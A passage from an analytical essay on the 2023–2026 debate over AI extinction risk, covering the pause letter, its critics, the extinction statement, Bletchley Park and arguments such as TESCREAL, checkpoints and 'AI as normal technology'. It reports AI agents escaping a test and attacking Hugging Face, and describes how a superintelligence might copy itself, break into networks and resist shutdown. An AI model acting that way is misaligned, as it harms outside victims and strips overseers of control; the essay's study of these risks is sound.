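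Critics focused most on Musk's signature, which was genuine. He had co-founded OpenAI and left on bad terms in 2018, and a pause would give its competitors time to catch up. Spinellis observed in *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI* that many signatories belonged to such companies. One was Emad Mostaque, the head of Stability AI, who tweeted after signing that he didn't think a six-month pause was the best idea. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* reported that the Musk Foundation was also the institute's largest listed donor in 2021, when it gave about €3.5 million.

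Tegmark replied that Musk had not helped draft the letter and that the theory about slowing down a competitor was "quite hilarious". But in April reporters found that Musk had registered a new AI company on 9 March, less than two weeks before the date on the letter. That makes the suspicion about Musk reasonable, but a wish to slow down a competitor can't explain why Bengio or Russell signed.

For *Why They're Worried* (2023), Struckman and Kupiec, two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, emailed 143 early signatories of the letter to ask why they had signed. They received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 people. Almost none had signed with much hope of a pause, and a large majority did not share the letter's apocalyptic fears. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Others wanted to get regulators' attention or give companies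 an excuse to be cautious. The paper shows that signing the letter was poor evidence of belief in existential risk. It cannot show how common each motive was, because it was coursework without peer review and three-quarters of the people emailed did not contribute.

### The reply from the "Stochastic Parrots" authors

The letter's first citation was *Stochastic Parrots*, which it used to support the claim that AI with "human-competitive intelligence" could pose profound risks. Bender objected that she and her co-authors had warned about concentrated power, oppression and damage to the information people rely on, not about AI that was too powerful. Tegmark replied, in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, that citing researchers meant claiming their support only for the sentence in question, but that was the sentence Bender disputed.

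On 31 March she, Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell published a joint reply through Gebru's institute, DAIR (2023). (Margaret Mitchell, who had also run ethics research at Google, is not the Melanie Mitchell who doubts the takeover scenario.) They supported some of the recommendations, such as watermarking, and agreed that unelected technology leaders should not make the decisions, but thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these points. They argued that talk of powerful digital minds leads people to trust the systems too much and to blame the machine for what its builders did. They wanted laws requiring companies to disclose their training data and model designs, and a say for the people most affected, such as artists whose work had been taken and workers traumatised by filtering a model's output.

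The four also wrote that the letter addressed none of the harms already happening, and listed exploited workers and stolen data, the spread of synthetic media, and the concentration of power. This is partly unfair, since the letter includes a question about propaganda and calls for watermarks and liability. They were right that it does not mention the workers or the data. On the day of their reply, the institute said it was also deeply concerned about discrimination, misinformation and harm to workers, and that working on present dangers did not rule out working on future ones.

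Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, considered the long-term concerns valid but thought that people had repeatedly used them to divert attention from present harms. He also feared that exaggerated claims would lead companies to lock down their models, making it harder for outsiders to find security flaws.

### Yudkowsky asks for more

Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little. In an article for TIME on 29 March, he wrote that the most likely result of building superhuman AI under anything like current conditions was that "literally everyone on Earth will die". He called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, a falling limit on the computing power anyone could use, and tracking of every specialised chip sold. He wrote that if a country outside the agreement built a forbidden data centre, other countries should be willing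 to destroy it by airstrike.

Yudkowsky also wanted diplomats to state that preventing extinction by AI took priority over preventing a full nuclear exchange. This led Vice to run the headline *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI*. Two days later, Yudkowsky protested in a note that he had not proposed nuclear strikes. He had meant that countries should bomb the data centre with conventional weapons even if its owner threatened nuclear retaliation. The distinction is real, but someone who doubts that AI will kill everyone would still see a proposal to risk nuclear war for little benefit.

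On 30 March, Fox News reporter Peter Doocy read Yudkowsky's prediction to White House press secretary Karine Jean-Pierre and asked whether she agreed that it did not sound good. According to Fox News' *White House responds to concerns about AI development*, she laughed and remarked on Doocy's delivery.

### Hinton and Bengio change position

Geoffrey Hinton was harder to ridicule. On 1 May, Metz (2023) reported in the *New York Times* that Hinton was leaving Google after more than a decade. The article was reprinted as *‘The godfather of AI’ leaves Google and warns of danger ahead*. Hinton had told the company in March that he was leaving, and had not signed the pause letter. He said that part of him regretted his life's work, and that it was hard to see how to stop bad actors from using it for bad things. He had once thought machines cleverer than people were 30 to 50 years away, or more,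 but no longer did. When some readers took his departure as an attack on Google, he replied that the company had acted very responsibly and that he wanted to speak without considering how it would be affected.

Bengio changed his position more gradually. At a press conference about the pause letter, he talked mainly about politics, saying that governments needed time to understand and audit the systems and that power was becoming dangerously concentrated. By the end of May he was warning of extinction, and told the BBC he felt "lost" over his life's work. In July he told a US Senate committee that he had revised his estimate of the time to human-level AI from decades or centuries to between a few years and a few decades.

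Hinton, Bengio and LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on neural networks. After Hinton and Bengio spoke out, opponents could no longer easily describe the worry as a concern of people who did not understand the technology. Both men had been surprised by how well their own methods worked, which is some evidence that progress was faster than insiders had expected. It is much weaker evidence about whether people could control the resulting systems, because building a neural network does not make anyone an expert on controlling one. Hinton's resignation makes it unlikely that he was promoting his employer's products, although he was 75 and had been thinking of retiring anyway.

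Geoffrey Hinton's new prominence also caused resentment. CNN asked why he had not supported Gebru when she lost her job at Google, where he also worked. He answered that her concerns were different from his and less "existentially serious". Bristow and colleagues list this kind of ranking of concerns among the grievances of ethics researchers.

### One sentence about extinction

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published its *Statement on AI Risk*, which was short enough for people with very different views to sign. The idea came from David Krueger, then at Cambridge. The signatories declared that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI" should be "a global priority alongside other ...". The statement gave no probability of extinction, described no mechanism and proposed no policy. In a preamble, the organisers explained that people found it difficult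 to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that the statement was meant to show how many experts shared the concern.

Hinton and Bengio headed the list of signatories. Eric Horvitz and Bart Selman also signed, 14 years after reporting that their panel was sceptical about any large-scale loss of control. So did Shiri Dori-Hacohen, a computer scientist who had objected in March when the pause letter cited her work. The largest difference from March was that the people building the systems signed: Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Altman had complained that the pause letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. The new statement required nothing of him, and Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) noted that its 22 words hardly contained more detail.

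To critics, the company heads' signatures discredited the statement, much as Musk's had discredited the letter. Gebru complained that some of those raising the alarm had invested billions of dollars in these companies. Two weeks before the statement, Altman had asked the Senate to create a licensing agency for powerful models, which some saw as an attempt to shut out smaller competitors. That month he also said OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the European Union's planned AI law, though he soon took this back. These are good reasons to discount Altman's signature, but they apply much less to the more than 100 AI professors who also signed, even if some of them earned income from the industry or had former students working in it.

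The vague wording is a bigger problem for anyone who treats the list as a count of believers. People who put the chance of extinction at 1 per cent and people who put it at 90 per cent could both honestly sign. The security expert Bruce Schneier signed, but after seeing the headlines he wrote that he did not think AI posed a risk of human extinction. He had taken the sentence to mean that the danger should be taken seriously, like pandemics and nuclear war.

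Politicians still responded to the statement. Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, shared it and wrote that his government was looking at it very carefully. When asked about it in Washington, Jean-Pierre said the country had to reduce the risks of AI before it could seize the opportunities.

### The Munk Debate and LeCun's answer

On 22 June, the Canadian series Munk Debates held a public debate in Toronto on the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat. Bengio and Tegmark argued for the motion, and LeCun and Melanie Mitchell argued against it.

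LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued that existing systems understood the world far less than people thought, that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate, and that engineers would learn to make advanced AI safe as they had learned to make jet engines reliable. He had recently called the idea of an AI takeover "preposterously ridiculous". In October he accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of lobbying to keep control of AI, and told Tegmark that Tegmark, Hinton and Bengio were giving ammunition to people who wanted to ban open research. When Andrew Ng also blamed large technology companies for promoting the fear of extinction, Hinton pointed out that he had left one so that he could speak freely about the risk. LeCun's employer also had an interest in the question, since Meta was letting others download and modify its models.

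In Toronto, about 67 per cent of the audience supported the motion before the debate and about 64 per cent afterwards. The organisers award victory to the side that gains support, so LeCun and Mitchell, who opposed the motion, won. The three-point change shows almost nothing about which side had the better arguments. LeCun and Mitchell had twice as many people to persuade as their opponents did. The voters had chosen to attend a debate about AI and did not represent the public, let alone researchers. "Poses a threat" could also mean a likely disaster or a remote one, so two people with the same opinion could have voted differently.

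### Nature takes a side

Five days later, *Nature* published an editorial urging people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. The editors wrote that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". They likened such talk to a magician's sleight of hand and argued that it helps technology companies by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulation. The editorial gave critics of the extinction warnings a boost comparable to the one Hinton's resignation had given the other side, because one of the most prestigious scientific journals was now making the distraction claim in its own name.

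The philosopher Huw Price, who had signed the pause letter and co-founded a Cambridge centre for the study of existential risk, thought *Nature*'s editors had ignored a basic rule of safety. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023) argued that the worse a possible accident is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. He estimated that about one commercial flight in 10 million has a serious accident, and took this as a crude upper limit on an acceptable risk to the human species. The editors would therefore have needed extraordinary confidence to dismiss the danger, and Price doubted they had the expertise to justify it.

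His rule is a strong objection to ignoring the risk altogether, but it doesn't settle how much attention the risk should get, which was also part of the editors' complaint. Price wanted researchers and governments to deal with both kinds of risk together, and called the recent polarisation "a wholly unnecessary distraction".

### Two camps in the press, and Bender's objection

The two communities could mostly ignore each other until the pause letter made that difficult in 2023. Its organisers asked everyone in AI to take a position at once. They also cited ethics researchers in support of a cause that several of those researchers opposed, so anyone who stayed silent might have seemed to agree.

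The warnings brought airtime to Tegmark, Yudkowsky, Hinton and the heads of the AI companies. Ethics researchers often appeared in the same reports, but they were responding to a subject that someone else had chosen. The four researchers who wrote "Stochastic Parrots" had said in March that they were dismayed by the positive coverage of the letter. Bristow and colleagues describe how press attention, open letters and social media posts made the tension more visible, along with a caricature of two opposing camps.

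The caricature fit Dori-Hacohen badly. Reuters presented her in March as one of the pause letter's critics, and she told the agency that less dramatic risks deserved more attention. But the letter had cited a paper of hers on how present-day AI could worsen existential threats such as nuclear war, and two months later she signed the extinction statement. Bristow and colleagues call people "surprising validators" when they share some views with each side and can help each understand the other. Such people are least visible when a reporter has room for only one quotation from each camp.

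By the summer, journalists were asking Bender about a "schism" between AI safety and AI ethics. She rejected the word in a blog post, part of which the technology news site OODA Loop reproduced. She wrote that a schism divides something that was once whole, and that the two fields had never been one. The separate origins of the two communities largely support her, although individual researchers had worked in both.

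Bender also complained that the framing hid important research. If a report presents the debate as a dispute between two sets of predictions, readers may conclude that both sides are guessing, even though one can point to documented cases of harm. But Bender described the other side's fears as fantasies, so her own account was not neutral about which research mattered.

### Bletchley Park

Sunak's government held an international AI Safety Summit on 1 and 2 November at Bletchley Park, where Turing and Good had worked during the war. It focused on frontier AI, especially misuse and loss of control. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The declaration also mentioned bias and privacy.

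The summit's short guest list included governments, leading AI companies and some researchers and civil society groups. Some British politicians objected to the invitation to China. More than 100 trade unions, rights organisations and individuals told Sunak in an open letter that the summit had marginalised the communities and workers most affected by AI, and that a small number of companies had too much influence over an event about rules for their own products. A few demonstrators outside wanted governments to go further and halt the development of more powerful AI.

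The organisers gave seats to two critics, the AI Now Institute and the Ada Lovelace Institute (a British research body concerned with the social effects of AI). But the unions still had no voice, and the main subject had already been decided. In London on the first day, the US vice-president, Kamala Harris, tried to widen the subject. She asked whether it is not existential for an old man when a faulty algorithm removes him from his health-care plan.

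At the summit, the British government also gave Bengio an official role leading an international scientific review of advanced AI. Eight months earlier, he had been asking governments for time to understand the technology. The review became the *International AI Safety Report* and would go to 30 governments.

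## The case against the extinction framing, and the replies

Critics of the 2023 warnings mainly call the scenarios untestable, suspect the companies' motives, distrust the movements behind the worry, expect people to step in before a catastrophe, or think AI will spread too slowly to cause one. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct several popular criticisms as premises and conclusions, but caution that the critics they quote may not accept every step.

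### Scenarios that nobody can test

People who call extinction by AI science fiction often have in mind Karl Popper's rule that a claim is scientific only if some observation could refute it. It is hard to say what would refute the claim that a future machine will destroy humanity. Another year without a catastrophe would not refute it, and if it came true, nobody would be left to record the result. Critics who also think governments should act only on scientific claims will conclude that governments should not act on this one.

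In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, published by the magazine Noema in July 2023, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two other researchers, one of the four a vice-president at Google, accept that a superintelligence could emerge and cause extinction. They object to planning for it because the unknowns multiply the further ahead anyone forecasts. In 2026 the industry newsletter Big Technology raised the same objection to estimates by AI company employees who put the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent or more, dismissing their figures as guesswork.

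Researchers can test some steps of the extinction scenario, though nobody can run the whole scenario as an experiment. The strict claim that it is untestable therefore goes too far. The case for a loss of control would weaken if AI systems became steadily easier to correct as they grew more capable, and it would get stronger if the more capable systems resisted correction more often.

Price answers the practical version of the objection with the example of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The day before, engineers at the company that supplied the booster seals had argued for hours that it was too cold to launch safely. They based this on their judgement of how the seals would behave, without large trials to support it. NASA's managers said afterwards that they had aimed for a risk of 1 in 100,000, while NASA engineers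 surveyed by the physicist Richard Feynman put it at about 1 in 100. Price argues that risk managers often have to work with contested expert estimates, since waiting for better ones is also a decision. He admits that the *Challenger* engineers had designed the part that failed, whereas nobody has yet designed the machine that worries AI researchers.

Richards and colleagues expected others to appeal to the size of the stakes, and compared that appeal to Pascal's wager, the argument that any chance of eternal damnation makes it rational to believe in God. If extinction is infinitely bad, any probability of it above zero gives an infinite expected harm, which outweighs every other problem. They are right to reject that calculation, but the case for worrying doesn't depend on infinite harm. A 1 in 1,000 chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 8 million expected deaths, which would justify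 a large effort, while a 1 in a billion chance amounts to eight, which would not. So the conclusion depends on the probability. Price says the probabilities that experts state are far from tiny, but *Big Technology* calls those same figures guesswork.

The four researchers also point out that societies spend little on preventing asteroid strikes because a strike is improbable. But astronomers can estimate how often large asteroids hit the Earth from old craters and surveys of the sky. No such record exists for superintelligence, so the comparison assumes the low probability it is meant to support. The objection works against anyone who confidently states a precise chance of doom, but it is a much weaker reason to ignore the danger, because a critic who says the chance is negligible is guessing too.

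### What companies stand to gain

Critics think that talk of extinction helps AI companies in ways besides making their products sound powerful. The benefits that Bristow and colleagues list include making jobs at the companies sound important and giving executives influence with ministers who are frightened and want expert help. Such talk also lets a company call for strict rules on future systems while avoiding rules on the ones it sells. Critics infer that companies have a motive to exaggerate the danger, and some also conclude that the danger is mostly invented.

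The motive is plausible, but the companies' conduct fits it only in part. Swoboda and colleagues looked for signs that the warnings had brought in money. Funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the alarm. They add that industries suspected of causing harm, such as tobacco and energy, have typically played it down. In July 2024 OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the US financial regulator that the company had used restrictive agreements to stop staff from reporting safety risks. If the complaint is accurate, OpenAI was trying to keep at least some alarming information private.

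The evidence from lobbying is similarly mixed. Altman's request for a licensing agency in 2023 fits the theory of regulatory capture. But OpenAI, Google and Meta resisted California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill to set binding rules against catastrophe. Companies can also profit from denying the danger. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the chip-maker Nvidia launched an alliance of more than 40 organisations to develop open security tools. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* describes the alliance as mostly a lobbying effort, meant to present open models as safety tools while politicians considered restricting them.

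The warnings may have hurt the companies considerably. *Big Technology* argues that frightened politicians could order pauses just when OpenAI and Anthropic need rapid growth before selling shares to the public, so the warnings would be terrible marketing. It adds that employees who speak out can gain book deals and new jobs, though this doesn't make them wrong. Nobody has worked out how much of any harm to the companies came from the warnings and how much from the models' actual behaviour, which would have alarmed politicians anyway.

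In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out and the Hype That Followed It*, the law professor Kate Klonick (2026) makes a version of the objection that is consistent with these facts. She borrows the term "criti-hype" from the historian Lee Vinsel for criticism that accepts an industry's grandest claims about itself, and so advertises the product while attacking it. She objects that OpenAI described its own failure as a feat by its models, although it had lowered their guardrails for the test and security specialists blamed badly built containment. She does not think the company staged the break-in.

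Klonick worries most that this description leads politicians to the wrong remedy. The day after OpenAI's announcement, two members of Congress proposed a law that would require large AI companies to be able to shut down their systems and would impose penalties of up to $20 million a day. In her view, a kill switch is meant for a machine that is too powerful, whereas the incident exposed a company with no outside oversight of its tests, no duty to disclose them in advance and no clear liability to its victim. She prefers mandatory incident reports, independent audits of containment and rules on who pays for the damage.

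These proposals are sensible whether or not anyone fears extinction, which is part of their appeal, but they don't conflict with that fear. A careless company is more dangerous if its product is capable, and Klonick concedes that safety researchers had warned for years about an agent that escapes and attacks an outsider. A fear can also be well founded even if someone profits from it, as locksmiths profit from the fear of burglars. The companies' interests are a reason to discount what they say about their own products and to look for evidence from people with less to gain.

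### TESCREAL and the history of an idea

Gebru and Torres object to the origins of the worry. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, rationalism, cosmism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind, and extropians were an especially optimistic group of transhumanists. Singularitarians look forward to superintelligence, and cosmists look forward to minds spreading through space. The rationalists in this list are an online community that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing on how to reason well.

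In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), Gebru and Torres argue that these movements share members and ideas, and inherited much from early twentieth-century eugenics, whose followers wanted to improve humanity through selective breeding. They think the movements still carry eugenicists' prejudices about race, class and disability. They argue that this outlook explains why companies treat artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that would match or exceed people across most tasks, as an obvious goal, and that talk of safety helps those companies escape responsibility for harm.

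Part of the history is well documented. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, became president of Britain's Eugenics Society soon afterwards. Bostrom co-founded an international transhumanist association in 1998. How widely people in AI hold these views today is less clear, and Bristow and colleagues report that critics of the bundle acknowledge this. People have also come to worry about AI for different reasons. Before most of these movements existed, Turing expected machines to take control, and Hinton and Bengio became alarmed by how well their own methods worked.

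Even a complete history of the idea's origins would not show that the danger is unreal. That would follow only if every idea with bad origins were false, and some are not. Karl Pearson, a committed eugenicist, gave statisticians their standard measure of correlation, which a researcher can use today to detect racial bias in software. Many people in AI safety consider the accusation unfair for this reason, and because they don't share the views attributed to them.

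History is more useful for examining what people count as a catastrophe. Ord's definition of existential risk covers anything that destroys humanity's long-term potential, which can include permanent technological stagnation. Someone who does not hope for a vast technological future may see nothing catastrophic in a stable, modest society. But almost every moral view counts everyone's death as a disaster. Bristow and colleagues make a related point using the philosopher John Rawls's distinction between a concept and conceptions of it. People can share a general concept, such as justice or AI safety, but disagree about what it requires, so a critic can reject the transhumanist conception of AI safety and keep the concept.

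*The TESCREAL Bundle* also makes an argument that doesn't depend on history. Engineers can check whether a system built for a defined task does that task safely, but they can't do this for AGI because nobody has specified what it is for or where people will use it. Gebru and Torres therefore urge researchers to build systems for defined tasks instead. Like Yudkowsky, though for very different reasons, they want the companies to stop trying to build AGI.

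### Many chances to intervene

The psychologist Steven Pinker's answer to the threat of an all-powerful computer is "don't build one." Swoboda and colleagues expand this into what they call the checkpoints argument. Before a superintelligence could destroy humanity, people would have to build it, give up control of the resources it runs on, automate the whole economy, let the machine have weapons of mass destruction, and then fail to switch it off. According to the argument, people can prevent the catastrophe because they could intervene at each of these points.

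Richards and colleagues base their account of the checkpoints on biology. They reject the idea that cleverer species naturally wipe out less clever ones. The spread of plants in the Late Devonian probably helped cause a mass extinction, and many of the victims were presumably more intelligent than plants. Species eliminate others by competing for the same resources, hunting them or changing their environment. The four researchers think AI cannot do any of these on its own. People mine its metals, make its chips and run its power stations, so, they argue, a superintelligence that understood its situation would want to keep them alive.

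That could change if machines took over every stage of production, but robotics is advancing much more slowly than software, and the researchers expect people to have many chances to reconsider. To guard against a superintelligence that persuades people to build or launch things for it, they propose training people and developing tools to resist manipulation by today's AI, much as companies already do with fraudulent emails.

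Swoboda and colleagues think most of these checkpoints would fail because they come too late. A superintelligence, by definition, far exceeds people at planning and persuasion. It could earn money on financial markets, break into military networks, and copy itself to other computers before anyone tried to switch it off. It might also make itself so useful to power grids and banks that shutting it down would cause chaos.

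This reply relies partly on the definition of superintelligence. A machine defined as better than people at thinking might still be unable to quickly obtain chip factories or run a mine, and the Noema essay emphasises this physical dependence. But a machine that still needed people could keep them working for it while taking away their power to decide anything. The essay offers little argument against this outcome, in which people survive but lose control.

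Swoboda and colleagues find the checkpoint before anyone builds a superintelligence more promising, but it also depends on two uncertain assumptions. The first is that people will recognise that they are about to build something dangerous, although AI models have repeatedly developed abilities that their makers did not predict. The second is that they will agree to stop. None of the leading laboratories joined the pause proposed in March 2023, when the money at stake was still fairly small. Some did pause training or releases in 2026, after incidents and under government pressure, so agreement seems easier to get once something has gone wrong.

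When an interviewer raised the scenario in 2016, Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, asked whether people wouldn't notice and turn the computers off. People at Hugging Face did notice an attack on the company, but only after tens of thousands of automated actions, according to Klonick. The company reported the attack five days before OpenAI said its models were responsible. Hugging Face is an AI company, so a less technical target might well have taken longer to notice. However, the attack was far from a takeover, and people stopped it.

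The checkpoints argument is more persuasive as a plan than as a reassurance. People will use these checkpoints only if somebody is watching for them and has the authority to act. The pause letter was an attempt to use one. A company may also pass a checkpoint without recognising it, because automating one more warehouse is a sensible commercial decision and humanity doesn't give up control of the economy at any single warehouse.

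### AI as a normal technology

The best-known recent alternative to the extinction view is *AI as Normal Technology*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, a doctoral candidate at Princeton, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They describe AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control without drastic laws or technical breakthroughs. They don't use "normal" to mean trivial. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, summarises their view as placing AI in the same category as electricity, the car and the internet.

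Their argument starts from the claim that AI helps or harms people when someone puts it to use, not when a laboratory develops it. AI gets from the laboratory to widespread use in four stages. Narayanan illustrates them with programming in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for the World Bank. First, researchers invent a method, such as the language model. A company then turns it into a product, such as an editor that writes code. Next, some people start using the product to make simple applications. Finally, organisations and habits change around it, and people might come to expect software made for them alone. This last stage can take decades, because it may involve new laws, retraining and agreement among rivals.

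A favourite example is Hinton's statement in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because AI would obviously outperform them. Prospect reported nine years later that the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, was using more than 250 AI models, mainly in radiology, and had hired 55 per cent more radiologists since Hinton's prediction. He has withdrawn the prediction, which failed even though the technology improved a great deal. But hospitals are cautious, heavily regulated buyers, so radiology is a favourable example for anyone who expects slow adoption.

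Slow adoption alone would not make AI safe, but Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue separately, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, that people can control AI without solving alignment, and that this doesn't look especially hard. A bank protects itself from a dishonest clerk by requiring a second signature on large transfers, and the rule works whatever the clerk wants. Similarly, an operator can restrict what an AI system is allowed to do and monitor it from outside. They think a system that redesigned itself would still face such limits, so they do not expect self-improvement to produce a superintelligence. They also consider superintelligence either incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition.

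"AI as Normal Technology" proposes preparing for unpleasant surprises by making society more resilient, for instance with better defences against cyberattacks. In a passage that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes, it warns that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology, because the likely harms would then be familiar ones such as inequality. A reviewer for the legal journal Jotwell adds that the paper's argument does not apply to laws against harms that AI already causes, such as deepfakes.

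Scott Alexander replied for the AI Futures Project, which had published *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid progress to superintelligence. His reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, disputes six of Narayanan and Kapoor's theses, including that AI will be adopted slowly, that superintelligence is impossible, and that AI can be controlled without being aligned. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not do much better than trained people at forecasting elections, or at persuading anyone to act against their own interest. Alexander sees no reason to think that evolution on the African savannah brought human forecasting anywhere near the best possible. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that people owe their abilities mainly to their tools, which now include AI, so better AI also produces better human forecasters.

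However, safety depends heavily on whether AI acts alone or people use it as a tool. A team of people with good tools may match an AI system at forecasting, but a company under pressure to cut costs may lay off the team. Narayanan and Kapoor would call that a choice about deployment, and regulators could in principle forbid it.

The safety argument is also easier to challenge than the economic one. A hospital may take 20 years to reorganise around a new model, but a criminal can use it on the day of its release. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, and one of the models involved was not yet on sale, so slow adoption by customers offered no protection. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that normal security practice would have contained the agents, but one of the richest AI companies failed at something they had described as not particularly hard.

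Thompson accepts much of their economic argument but not their view of safety. Their reply to him, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, still favours resilience over nonproliferation (preventing powerful models from spreading). They argue that nonproliferation depends on a single barrier, which may fail, while resilience spreads defences across society. But they now warn that governments must invest heavily in resilience or be forced into extraordinary measures that are more burdensome and less effective, so their optimism depends partly on governments acting in time.

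*AI as Normal Technology* predicts rapid technical progress but slow effects, so a new model that passes every test would not refute it. When some readers warmed to the essay after the disappointing release of GPT-5, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote it, said these readers had misunderstood it. They also decline to describe the world of 2035 or 2045, because they think people still have too much say in how it turns out. This is consistent, but it makes their view almost as hard to test as the scenarios it opposes. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens suspects that the essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true. That may be so, but the essay's appeal, like the history of transhumanism, reveals little about AI.

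### How the critics disagree with one another

News reports often group Gebru, Bender, Melanie Mitchell, Narayanan and Kapoor together as sceptics, though their views of AI are quite different. Bender, the first author of "Stochastic Parrots", is the most dismissive of the technology and treats the fear of a takeover as a product of hype. In her essay rejecting talk of a "schism", she suggested that elites worry about extinction because AI is unlikely to hurt them unless it hurts everyone else first. Bristow and colleagues cite the essay as an example of a critic finding nothing of value in the other side's work.

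Gebru distrusts the people who warn of extinction as much as the warnings themselves, especially those who praised AI's potential before they called it dangerous. Her remedy, giving up AGI, is more radical than most because it would require several of the largest AI companies to abandon their stated purpose.

Mitchell can imagine a superintelligence, but she told *El País* in 2024 that she didn't believe it would disregard human values, such as the wrongness of killing people. Bostrom answers this kind of argument with the orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence can accompany almost any goal. A machine could understand that people object to being killed and still not care.

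The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon support Mitchell's side in a 2022 paper, which Swoboda and colleagues name as one of the few rigorous academic criticisms of the existential-risk view. Müller and Cannon argue that the usual case for the risk uses "intelligence" in two senses. That case assumes a machine would escape human control because it is intelligent in the broad sense, which should include the ability to reflect on its goals. It also assumes the machine would keep a foolish goal because it is intelligent only in the narrow sense of being good at achieving whatever goal it has. A defender can answer that narrow intelligence would be dangerous enough if it included planning, persuasion and engineering, and that a machine might reflect on its goal and find no reason to change it.

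Of these critics, Narayanan and Kapoor think most highly of AI. They compare it to electricity, expect it to change work profoundly, and complain that only in Silicon Valley would anyone call them sceptics. They would let AI spread while strengthening society's defences, whereas Gebru would end the pursuit of AGI. If Bender is right about how little the systems can do, the transformation Narayanan and Kapoor expect may never come. Because the critics disagree in these ways, a reader can't simply treat their combined authority as support for a single position.

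### Positions that reject the choice

Some researchers think that present harms could help cause a catastrophe. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) uses Ord's idea of a risk factor, something that makes an existential catastrophe more likely or weakens the response to one. For example, a war between great powers might not end humanity but could push governments to develop worse weapons.

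They trace several such paths from AI that already existed in 2022. Social media companies use AI to choose posts that hold people's attention, which spreads anger and falsehoods. In a pandemic deadlier than COVID-19, fewer people might then trust advice about vaccines or quarantine, and more would die. Rivalry over AI between nuclear powers could raise the chance of a first strike or encourage companies to skip safety work. Cheap surveillance could help a repressive government stay in power indefinitely, which would count as an existential catastrophe under Ord's definition even if nobody died.

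The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh calls the combined threat from such harms accumulative risk, in contrast to decisive risk, in which one very advanced system causes a sudden disaster. Accumulative risk doesn't require superintelligence or an AI with its own goals. AI-driven manipulation, cyberattacks and economic disruption gradually weaken institutions, and each harm makes the others harder to repair. A shock that society could once have survived, such as a financial crisis or a war, then causes a permanent collapse.

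These accounts give researchers on both sides a reason to study the same problems, and they avoid some of the objections to the takeover scenario. But they describe possible causes without measuring how much each adds to the risk. Almost anything that damages public trust might count as a cause, so a funder would still need to know which harms matter most. Some ethics researchers may also dislike the reasoning, because it seems to make a wrongful arrest important only if it adds to existential risk.

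Swoboda and colleagues examine a stronger claim, which they call the argument from human frailty. According to this argument, AI can threaten humanity only through human failings such as carelessness, greed or malice. On this view, people already have ordinary reasons to correct those failings, so they need not devote many resources to studying takeover by machines. Swoboda and colleagues reply that the premise is either doubtful or empty. Several groups could each act reasonably and still create a danger together. If that also counts as human frailty, so does every accident with any technology, and the argument no longer helps anyone decide what to do. Finding out which failings matter most might require research on extreme scenarios.

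Another reason to reject the choice, according to Bristow and colleagues, is that people's views don't divide into two sets. They list many separate questions, including whether anyone can measure intelligence, whether AI companies have too much power, and whether publishing models openly is dangerous. A person's answer to one is often a poor guide to the others. Bristow and colleagues do find real differences between the communities. Safety researchers tend to think about the greatest number of people, including future generations, while ethics researchers prioritize the worst off. Ethics researchers also hold developers responsible for what they build, whereas many safety researchers believe competition leaves developers less freedom than they appear to have.

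Bristow and colleagues suggest that governments could assign different risks to different departments, and that researchers could test disputed claims together and admit openly when an opponent is right. Separate departments would let people work without first agreeing about extinction, but somebody would still have to divide the budget. Some ethics researchers reject reconciliation. Others would accept it if safety researchers acknowledged that talk of extinction helps AI companies, whether or not the danger is real.

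Safety researchers also make the more practical complaint that ethics recommendations are hard to turn into engineering. Stopping a robot from disabling its camera is a clear assignment, but a programmer told to respect affected communities or correct an imbalance of power doesn't know what to change. Even "treat both groups equally" is ambiguous, as the dispute over the American court software showed.

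The complaint is fair about some recommendations, but the same difficulty exists in alignment, where it is less visible. Bristow and colleagues point out that "what people want" could mean their stated wishes, their behaviour or their long-term interests, and that people who have been deprived all their lives may have learned to ask for little. An engineer who aligns a system with human preferences has to choose among these meanings, and among the preferences of people who disagree. Some ethics research has also led to specific improvements, such as the lower error rates that Raji and Buolamwini found in face-analysis software. Other recommendations were never meant for engineers. Legislatures have to decide whether the police should use face recognition at all.

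## Does talk of extinction draw attention away from present harms?

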